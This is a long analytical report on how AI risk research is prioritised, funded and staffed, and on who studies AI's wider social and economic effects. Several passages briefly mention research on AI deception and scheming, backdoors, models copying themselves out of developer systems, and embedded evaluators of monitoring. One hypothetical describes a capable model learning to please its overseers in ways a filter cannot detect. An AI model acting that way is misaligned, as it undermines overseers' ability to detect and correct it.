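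Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that, given the political climate, bias is "something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they help people adopt a product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation.

The scores measure how fully someone described a test, so a detailed description of a poor test could still get a 3. The study also left out biosecurity tests and effects on society, such as inequality and the concentration of authority. A developer could therefore do excellent research on bioweapons risks or effects on jobs and get no credit for it in the scores.

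### Safety papers and ethics papers

Some research on wider effects appears under the name "AI ethics". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 from the two main conferences on AI ethics, up to July 2025. Racial disparities, facial recognition, algorithmic management of workers and the lack of any way to challenge automated decisions came up almost entirely in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors and collusion between AI agents came up almost entirely in the safety papers. Researchers in both fields studied how to explain a model's behaviour, improve benchmarks and address weak governance. Misuse, long a concern in safety, is also getting more attention in ethics.

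An AI model scored each paper from 1 to 4 for how directly it engaged with the other field and for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. About 95.4% of papers scored low on both. Of the other 163, 59 scored high on both. These 59 often applied a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a model should learn. None of them dealt with making models robust to attack, compared with about 20% of the low-scoring papers.

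Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4% "disengagement", which they define as a deliberate refusal to engage. The scores can't show that the lack of engagement is deliberate. Someone writing about classifiers that fail on blurry images has no particular reason to discuss fair lending.

The model's scores also call for some caution. When the two researchers scored a sample of papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then reread the disagreements along with the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the check was no longer independent. The broad finding probably still holds, because 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, which is much easier for a model to judge.

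### Why the counts look so different

The four counts are compatible, because they cover different institutions and divide the work in different ways.

| Count | Sample | Period | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, safety review | 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed | To November 2023 | Most preprints, and studies of a single application |
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 safety papers from five companies and six universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | Work done entirely elsewhere |
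| Reuel and colleagues | 186 release reports and 248 later sources | Collected July to October 2025 | Inequality, authority and biosecurity |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, comparison | 1,780 safety and 1,775 ethics papers | To July 2025 | Ethics papers outside two conferences |

The choice of categories greatly affects how varied the research looks. The safety review treats noise, changing data and adversarial attacks as separate types of risk. Strauss and colleagues use a single category for testing and evaluation, which includes making models robust to minor changes. The same papers could therefore look much more varied in the review than in Strauss and colleagues' count.

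It also matters whether people count papers or citations. Company papers in the Strauss sample had 78 citations on average and university papers had 22. Suppose there are ten research topics. Companies write 20 papers, 15 of them on alignment and testing, and universities write 80 papers, eight on each topic. Alignment and testing then account for 31 of the 100 papers. If every paper gets the average number of citations for its kind of institution, they account for

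(15 × 78 + 16 × 22) / (20 × 78 + 80 × 22) ≈ 46%

of the citations. A student choosing a topic from the best-known papers would see a more concentrated field than a librarian would.

None of these counts gives a reliable figure for research on unemployment or power centralisation. The comparison of safety and ethics comes closest, because its ethics papers include some on working conditions, but economists mostly publish elsewhere. The Stanford payroll studies and the work of central banks are mostly outside all four samples. The counts therefore support the claim that AI companies publish little on some wider effects, but not that researchers in general neglect them.

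A better comparison would search the economics, medicine, political science and computer science literature for each of the 24 Delphi risks. It would also count staff and money, since one large uplift trial can cost more than dozens of benchmark papers.

### When a severe risk is a poor research priority

Even if experts agreed on severity and someone counted all the research perfectly, it wouldn't follow that the most severe risks should get the most research. What matters to a funder is how much difference the next study would make. In simple terms,

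value of a study = loss if the harm happens × reduction in its probability because of the study

Suppose one disaster would cost $1 trillion and another $100 billion, and each has a 10% chance of happening. A $10 million study of the larger disaster lowers its chance to 9.99%, which is worth $100 million. The same money spent studying the smaller disaster lowers its chance to 9%, which is worth $1 billion, or ten times as much.

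In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts rate the importance and tractability of research topics from a list of 105. They ran the survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, between December 2024 and March 2025. Importance meant that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Experts rated both from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the two average scores for each topic.

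| Research topic | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 |

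Experts considered access control and evaluations of deception equally important, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much on access control. O'Brien and colleagues say that security engineering probably needs larger programmes lasting several years, so a topic that is a poor choice for a small foundation can still be a good one for a government.

The results favour the narrow agenda, since six of the ten highest-ranked topics are evaluations of dangerous capabilities. But the researchers deliberately left governance and social topics off the list, so nobody could rank a study of junior hiring against a biology test. The survey is also small, with only three or four people behind each score in the table. The researchers mainly invited people who had published on the topics, and these people may have favoured their own work.

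A severe risk might not need much more research for other reasons. People may already know what to do, as the Singapore Consensus says of many recent incidents, or a company may already have the missing information. Environmental harm stayed above 10% in the Delphi study, but developers could report the energy their models use without new research on how to measure it.

Research can also make a risk worse by speeding up AI development, which was the objection to METR's chart. One survey respondent had a similar worry about predicting new abilities, the top-ranked topic.

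The value of research on inequality and unemployment depends on whether the findings would change policy. If a government would pay for the same training places whether AI or high interest rates had reduced junior hiring, finding out the cause has little practical value. If it would tax AI companies in one case and wait for interest rates to fall in the other, a study that settled the question could be worth far more than it cost, even though unemployment is no more severe than in the first example.

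Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how tractable each risk was, and they suggest that a later panel should. But experts may struggle to quantify what one study would achieve. The interval for dangerous capabilities is 9.5 percentage points wide, much larger than the effect of either study in the example above. The better one lowered a probability by one point and the worse one by a hundredth of a point. Experts would probably find it easier to look at two proposed studies and say which decisions each result could change.

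## Whether widening the agenda crowds out work on severe risks

A funder has to choose between two studies only if it can't pay for both. If the money, people and access used to study junior hiring would never have gone to research on bioweapons risk, then widening the agenda takes nothing away from work on severe risks. Yet those who favor a wider agenda and those who favor a narrow one have each accused the other of crowding out their work.

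In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line alongside a similar Washington Post article. That October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said that calling hypothetical harms more important diverts money and legislators' attention from existing ones. Kasirzadeh likewise thinks a focus on extinction becomes counterproductive when it crowds out complementary research. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the opposite complaint, that small modern problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.

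At least four resources could be scarce: public attention, money, skilled staff, and time with a model before its release. It makes sense to consider each separately, since one can run out while others are plentiful.

### What headlines about extinction do to other worries

The best evidence on crowding out concerns public attention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

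One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing quality would not vary between groups. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines.

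| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
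| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by luck.

The extinction headlines mostly left worry about immediate harms unchanged or raised it slightly. Only one result looks like distraction, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. The third experiment didn't repeat it. The unadjusted p-value there implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 would be surprising, though a small fall is still possible.

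The experiments measured people's reactions to five headlines, which is very different from following two years of news coverage. The hypothesis also covers only one direction. Testing Yudkowsky's complaint would require the reverse experiment, measuring whether stories about biased lending make people less worried about extinction.

### Why public concern is not a research budget

Survey ratings of extinction and bias could both rise while research on one of them shrank. A respondent can give both a score of 8, but a foundation with $10 million that spends $7 million on one has $3 million left for the other.

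The few people who decide on research, such as programme officers at foundations and research directors at AI companies, are also unusual, and may respond very differently from paid survey participants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

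Topics sometimes compete for limited time on official agendas. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Adding another session on fairness would have meant dropping a different session or extending the day. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments could better handle the wider harms, which is reasonable if those bodies do so.

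In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the distraction argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

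They found little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the worry about AI. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks.

Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves. One of the examples is double-edged, though. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. This shows that present harms still got attention. It also gives the other camp something to complain about, since Newsom objected that the vetoed bill overlooked smaller, specialised models. (He was also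 worried about the burden on the state's AI companies, so it isn't a clean case of one concern crowding out another.)

### A first look at the record, in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues took much of their evidence from Grunewald's *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023). Grunewald was annoyed that people on both sides asserted their claims without checking them. Interest in existential risk had jumped that spring, after the release of GPT-4 and several public warnings, so Grunewald looked at what happened next to policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants.

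President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as severe risks. Well-known critics of biased AI gained followers at least as fast as before. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year.

Grunewald also built a simple causal model of search interest from January 2022. In the model, searches for AI in general affect searches for existential risk, and both affect searches for a topic such as algorithmic bias. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches for existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.

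The model leaves out anything else that could drive both kinds of search. Suppose a Senate hearing features one witness on extinction and another on racial bias, and people look up both. That would show up in the model as interest in extinction causing interest in bias. Copyright is also a poor test, since people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI. Grunewald called this weak evidence and admitted that the model was inaccurate. The grants are more persuasive, but there were only a handful, they went to prominent organisations, and foundations often take many months to change their priorities.

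### Two pots of money

Three years later, the sums are much larger. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects estimates for 13 funders and includes a slightly broader range of Coefficient's grants.

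| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Eight others | About $32 million | About $238 million |
| Total | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion |

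The totals count some money twice because funders give to each other, and they lack 2025 figures for two of the smaller funders. Even so, funding probably about tripled in a year.

Money for the wider agenda has grown too. In October 2025 ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). The initiative covers the arts, work, democracy, education and security. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI grants 18 million to advance people centered AI* announced the first grants in 2026. The pledge averages $100 million a year, and the safety funders expect to give about 18 times that in 2026. But this comparison leaves out the universities, central banks and statistical offices that pay for most research on jobs from their ordinary budgets.

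Funding for the wider agenda and for work on severe risks comes mostly from separate sources. The Mellon Foundation, best known for supporting the arts and humanities, probably wouldn't have paid for a biology trial if Humanity AI had never existed. The funding does overlap in a few places. Coefficient has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is adding work on the economics of AI to its benchmarks and data. The OpenAI Foundation regards economic impacts as part of its work on resilience, but is developing a separate programme for them "given the scale of the economic transition".

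Funding has grown for both severe-risk research and the wider agenda, which makes serious crowding out of funding unlikely in 2026. It doesn't prove that neither takes money from the other, since one might have grown even faster alone.

This could change, because much of the money depends on the value of AI companies. After Anthropic sold shares to the public this autumn, KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that the company had pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude's estimate was 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher. After a crash like that, a study of junior hiring and a biology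 trial could easily compete for the same grant.

### The person who reads the proposals

Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time. In May 2026 it was advertising for more grantmakers, who find, assess and sometimes create projects to fund. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year.

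The writer Scott Alexander doubted this. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away millions with temporary staff. Coefficient replied that some groups want other funders, some fall below its standard for extra money, and some are waiting for a grantmaker to have time for them. Only the last reason is a shortage of staff, and the second shows that even a funder with a billion dollars turns down good proposals.

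If the estimate is about right, widening the agenda can delay more funding for other work than it uses. A grantmaker who moves $30 million a year and spends two weeks assessing a $300,000 study of AI and junior hiring delays more than $1 million in other grants. A safety funder could avoid most of this delay by hiring an economist to run a separate programme, which seems to be roughly what the OpenAI Foundation plans to do.

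Researchers are scarce as well. On a rough count, 1,100 people were working full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, though it misses many at universities. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to do them. It has started recruiting from other fields, with $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman found an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on safety.

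Few of those mathematicians would otherwise have studied benefits offices, and few labour economists would have worked on pathogens. The two agendas are more likely to compete for people whose skills suit both. Someone who can design a randomised trial, get ethics approval and recruit 500 participants could measure biological uplift one year and loneliness the next. Experienced managers can also work on either agenda.

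Nobody seems to have measured how often this crowding out happens, though it wouldn't be very hard. Researchers could follow everyone who published on dangerous capabilities in 2023, record how many had moved to wider effects by 2026, and do the same for moves in the other direction. Institutes could ask people who turned down a job what they did instead. Until someone collects this evidence, claims that wider research is taking talented people away from severe risks, or that safety research is taking them away from everything else, are guesses.

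### The weeks before release

Time with an unreleased model looks like the scarcest of the four. Only a few people get it, and it ends when the model comes out. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model's possible abilities.

Two teams can question the same model at once if the developer has enough computing power. But the developer's own staff are in short supply, and they have to set up secure accounts, explain how the model works and read the results before anyone decides on a release. A tenth outside team might therefore slow down the other nine.

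Most research on wider effects, such as payroll studies and trials in schools, starts after a model's release and so needs no testing time beforehand. Some useful pre-release tests take little extra work, such as comparing a new model's mistakes with those of existing models or checking how it responds when users say goodbye. Others take longer. A trial that tests volunteers' unaided work a week after they practise with the model would take up at least a quarter of a 27-day testing window, although it could run alongside other tests.

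The developers don't appear to publish how many hours each outside team had, which requests they refused, or which tests they dropped for lack of time. Without this information, an outsider can't tell whether a test of emotional dependence has ever displaced a biology test. Logging it would take little effort and reveal little that a competitor could use.

### Dividing 44 researchers

If some staff can do either kind of work, how should an institute divide them? Take an invented case. Question A concerns a severe risk, has a weight of 100 and already has 40 researchers. Question B concerns a wider effect, has a weight of 20 and has 4. Suppose the value of the research grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so that each new person on a question adds less than the one before:

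total value = 100 × ln(people on A) + 20 × ln(people on B)

One more person then adds about 100/40 = 2.5 on A and 20/4 = 5 on B. (These are rates, and a whole extra person on B adds only 4.5 because the return falls as people join.) The next person should therefore join B, even though A matters five times as much.

The total is highest when staff are in proportion to the weights. Five-sixths of 44 is about 37, which leaves 7 for B.

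| People on A | People on B | Total value compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0 |
| 37 | 7 | +3.4 |
| 30 | 14 | −3.7 |
| 22 | 22 | −25.7 |

Moving three people helps a little. Moving ten hurts slightly more than moving three helps, and an equal split is far worse than moving no one. People who fear a wider agenda may be picturing the equal split, while its supporters picture moving three people.

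With these numbers, B has a tenth as many people as A, so it should get more people if its work is worth more than a tenth as much. Someone who gives B a weight of 5 would want to cut its staff from four to two. Grunewald eventually decided that the argument about distraction was itself a distraction, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would have nothing left to argue about. He is partly right, because the weights matter a great deal, but two people who both accept weights of 100 for A and 20 for B can still disagree about who should move, for at least two reasons.

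The first is that skills may not transfer. Suppose someone who moves from A to B is only 40% as useful there as a specialist. A loses about 2.5 and B gains only 1.9, so the move is a mistake. It would be worthwhile only if the person were at least a little over half as useful as a specialist. The institute should keep its virologists on A and hire a labour economist, who adds 4.5 to B without taking anyone from A. But if the institute has a fixed number of posts, hiring the economist means not replacing the next virologist who leaves.

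A deadline also changes the answer. If A has to be finished before the next generation of models arrives, work on it might be worth twice as much this year as later. A's weight would then rise to 200, and one more person would add 5 on either question. The present split of 40 to 4 would therefore be right, and the three people should wait until the deadline has passed.

B can also have a deadline. For example, the test of how well officials understand their own bills has to start before they adopt AI. If B's weight doubles too, the best split goes back to 37 and 7.

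### Support that one agenda can win for the other

The example so far assumes that every person who works on B is lost to A. Kasirzadeh argues that the agendas can help each other, because visible short-term safety benefits can "legitimize and sustain" long-term investment in work on existential risk. Legislators who can see what last year's research prevented may be more willing to fund research on a disaster that has never happened. In the example, A loses 7.8 and B gains 11.2 when three people move to B. If their results persuaded a government to fund three new posts on A, those posts would make up A's loss and B would keep its gain.

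Kasirzadeh doesn't give a case in which this happened. The American institute's trouble with a broad definition of safety suggests that a narrow programme can also lose support by being associated with wider effects. The outcome probably depends on whether the wider work is popular with the government in power.

The benefit could also come from the research itself, if Kasirzadeh is right that accumulated damage makes society more fragile. As a first step, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes ways existing AI could magnify other threats, but it does not estimate how much these effects matter.

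Some of the people most worried about extinction argue that explaining one danger of a technology rarely reassures anyone about the others, and that most measures against one danger either help with the others or don't affect them. The survey experiments mildly support the first claim. The second is plausible for measures such as letting outsiders inspect models, which would help them look for secret loyalties as well as bias.

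Arvind Narayanan, one of the founders of STABL, has said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He noticed that people concerned with bias and people concerned with catastrophe had both gained from events such as Biden's executive order, even though they were unwilling to work together. Both groups lost that order when President Trump revoked all of it in January 2025, and nobody can say whether a narrower one would have survived.

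### Where the two agendas pull apart

Some measures do conflict. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be trade-offs and give the example of cleaning bias and abuse out of training data, which may be a priority for someone worried about present harms but may seem useless to someone worried about a superintelligent AI. Hazra and colleagues favour open weights, which are another example because nobody can recall a published model.

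A fix that works on current models can also fail on more capable ones. Suppose a developer stops its chatbot from flattering users by filtering its replies. Once the complaints end, the developer is no longer under pressure to find out why training produced flattery. If a much more capable model then learned to please its overseers in ways the filter couldn't recognise, the earlier success would have made things worse. Research on users and research on control would help each other here only if someone kept working on the cause after the complaints stopped.

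Research on severe risks and research on other topics are most likely to compete directly inside a single institute with a fixed headcount, in the few weeks before a model's release. The institute's virologists and economists can work at the same time. But if the biology trial and the trial of emotional dependence both need the same two people to recruit volunteers and run the sessions, the director has to postpone one, and the model may be released before that trial starts.

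## Who should study the wider effects and who can act on the results

A director who has to postpone a trial of emotional dependence can ask someone else to run it, though nobody has every advantage. The model's developer already has the conversation records, a university has less to lose from an unwelcome result, and a government can change the law once the result is known.

| | Data | Independence | Power to act |
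|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Detailed usage data and unreleased models, but only their own | Weak, because a bad result can cost sales or invite regulation | Can quickly change a product or delay a release, but can't change taxes or a rival's model |
| Universities and independent bodies | Surveys, experiments and whatever companies share | Stronger, unless a company pays or approves publication | Mostly persuasion |
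| Governments | Tax and benefit records, and the power to require reports | No products to sell, but ministers may dislike some findings | Taxes, benefits, training and law |

Most useful studies need at least two of these groups to cooperate, so a lot depends on the terms they agree.

### The view from inside a developer

Anthropic has long argued that safety researchers need close contact with frontier systems. In its May 2026 agenda for the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic says the same about research on security, the economy and society. The Institute uses information from inside the company to study four areas:

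- economic diffusion, or who adopts AI and what happens to jobs, productivity and pay
- threats and resilience, including whether AI favours attackers and how insurers and regulators could respond faster
- AI systems "in the wild", or how AI changes the people and organisations that use it
- AI-driven research and development, including AI that helps to build its successors

In return for this access, the Institute promises to publish research on where society most needs to invest in resilience, information about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's own work, and more detailed usage data. It also expects to influence the company's decisions. Its findings will go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose mission is to keep Anthropic working for humanity's long-term benefit. A university economist who finds something worrying can only publish it, with no assurance that anyone at the company will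 read it.

Closeness to developers matters most for the last of the four areas, because much of the research on frontier models happens inside a few companies. It matters less for employment, since the Stanford economists could work with Anthropic's published data. But Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can report authoritatively on where their training data came from, what their models cost and who moderates the content.

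### Two hundred million dollars and fourteen grants

Developers also pay outsiders to study wider effects. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged $200 million to a research fund on AI's economic impact. ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that few details were available at first, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were both moving towards selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) gave the details in July. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and none will be below $1 million. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, but individuals can't.

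OpenAI's programme is much smaller. In August it chose 14 projects from more than 400 responses, according to *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026). The projects share $1 million in cash, or about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's smallest grant would match the cash for all 14 projects. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) notes that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum. One project pairs the conservative American Enterprise Institute with the liberal Urban Institute.

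Both companies influence what their grantees study. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) required applicants to name the OpenAI policy proposals that their work would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". Applicants could use the money to criticize those proposals, but not to study subjects OpenAI had left out. Anthropic's fund also builds on the company's own policy proposals, but it welcomes ambitious projects on other subjects.

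It is less clear who controls the findings. Anthropic wants grantees to share their findings publicly at key milestones, but its agenda doesn't say whether the company can review a paper first. OpenAI's announcement says only that the projects will run for six months and report in 2027. The clearest promise covers a smaller programme, Anthropic's $5 million fund for tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. Anthropic says those grantees will "work fully independently" and publish their tests for any developer to use. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) also commits $5 million to what it calls independent research on people aged 13 to 17.

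Researchers who need OpenAI's data face stricter terms. In June, OpenAI (2026) invited economists to join its Economic Research Exchange, which offers $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, or $115,000 for a year-long project. Researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement, never see conversations, and share interim findings with OpenAI's economists. They design and analyse the study independently, but have to publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path".

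OpenAI says the review will protect accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are reasonable, and a reviewer can usually point to the sentence that breaks a rule. "Appropriate context" is much vaguer. For example, it is unclear whether an economist who finds that customers cut junior hiring by 8% must also report that those customers' sales grew. A good paper might well include that, but the economist should decide.

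### Findings that stay in the drawer

In December 2025, four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible economic harms (*OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). They said this had contributed to at least two departures, including that of economist Tom Cunningham in September. In his farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

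According to WIRED, OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope to include AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Even if true, this doesn't answer the complaint, because a team can study more subjects and still hold back the worst results. These accounts don't show which papers OpenAI held back, if any. Miles Brundage, who had led a team preparing for much more capable AI and left OpenAI in October 2024, had made a similar complaint earlier. He complained that the company had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research, Fortune (2024) reported.

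Strauss and colleagues expect this sort of problem at any AI company, because the people best placed to see a product's harms also have financial and reputational reasons to play them down. They point to Character.AI, which faces lawsuits alleging that its chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A finding that such a product is addictive could help the plaintiffs.

A company can mislead the public without publishing anything false. Suppose its economists complete ten sound studies, and five find harm. If the company publishes only two of those five, along with all five that didn't find harm, readers see harm in 29% of the studies instead of half. A public register would help more than checking the published papers for errors, which wouldn't reveal the omission. The company would list each study when it began, so outsiders could ask what had happened to the missing three.

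Anthropic has shown that a developer doesn't always hide bad news. It published usage data that helped economists link AI to weaker hiring of young workers, and its chief executive has repeatedly warned about job losses. But Anthropic also markets itself as the responsible AI company, and warning that its technology will transform the economy can also help its business. A better test of its independence would be whether it publishes a study showing that Claude does more harm than a competitor's model.

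### Who is left at the universities

Universities can check the companies' work only if they keep people with the skills to do so. Frazier and Bharat Chandar, one of the economists behind the American payroll study, warn in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that expertise is moving into a "Silicon Tower" of AI companies. They say company researchers use models months ahead of the public ones. At OpenAI, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour.

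If that figure is about right, an economist at a university may fall behind even with the same talent and data. Higher academic salaries wouldn't fix this, and Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that universities shouldn't try to match the industry's pay anyway. They could instead ask for early access to models for research.

Researchers can work at an AI company without leaving their university for good. OpenAI has resident economists who are professors at Carnegie Mellon and Wharton, and visiting doctoral students from MIT, Berkeley and Harvard. They can take what they learn back to their departments. But a young researcher whose next three papers depend on OpenAI's data has an obvious reason not to upset the company. Universities could reduce this pressure by paying the salaries themselves and by agreeing with the company, before work starts, that researchers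 have the right to publish.

### Access to usage data

Strauss and colleagues recommend structured access, in which outsiders can analyse a company's records under fixed rules. In one version, a researcher would send an analysis to a secure server, which would run it on the records and return totals without revealing any conversation. The server could withhold any total based on fewer than, say, 50 people.

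To study junior hiring, the researcher would also need payroll records. A statistical office could match firms in the two datasets, remove their names and let the researcher compare hiring at firms that delegate whole tasks to AI with hiring at similar firms that don't. The AI usage data would have to include business customers who build a developer's model into their own software, because a firm that automates its bookkeeping is quite likely to be one of them. Strauss and colleagues complained in 2025 that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered people using the company's app but not these business customers.

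OpenAI's Exchange already has some of these features. The main one missing is an outside body to choose the projects and settle disputes about publication. This matters because a company that picks its own researchers can avoid awkward ones without censoring any papers.

Both companies and researchers would need legal protection. Companies may be reluctant to share records that could later be used against them in court, so Strauss and colleagues think liability "safe harbors" are probably necessary. A researcher who opens 200 accounts posing as lonely teenagers, to see how a chatbot responds, may break the company's terms of use. A law could protect people who do this in good faith, keep personal data secure and report dangerous flaws privately first. The protection should apply to the sharing and testing but not to any harm they reveal, so that a company can't escape a lawsuit about an addictive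 product by handing its records to a university.

A government could also make reporting compulsory, since a company can stop voluntary disclosure when the numbers turn bad. Anthropic (2026) supports this in its Economic Policy Framework, which calls for AI developers, including Anthropic, to report on how people use their models and what happens to workers. It also calls for a small government unit to track AI in each sector of the economy. But governments face pressure too. Britain's ministers told their own institute not to focus on bias, and a minister facing an election may not want monthly figures on jobs lost to AI.

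### Evaluators at the next desk

In autumn 2026 the companies began to let outside evaluators work among their staff. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have employee-like access. It also said that evaluators need independence as well as expertise, and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

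Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether the arrangement would create meaningful oversight. Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a partial answer. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the risk worse, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR still had the right to disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the redacted material.

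OpenAI's version came in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge, but welcomed it because credible partners were doing valuable work and nobody had forced OpenAI to allow it.

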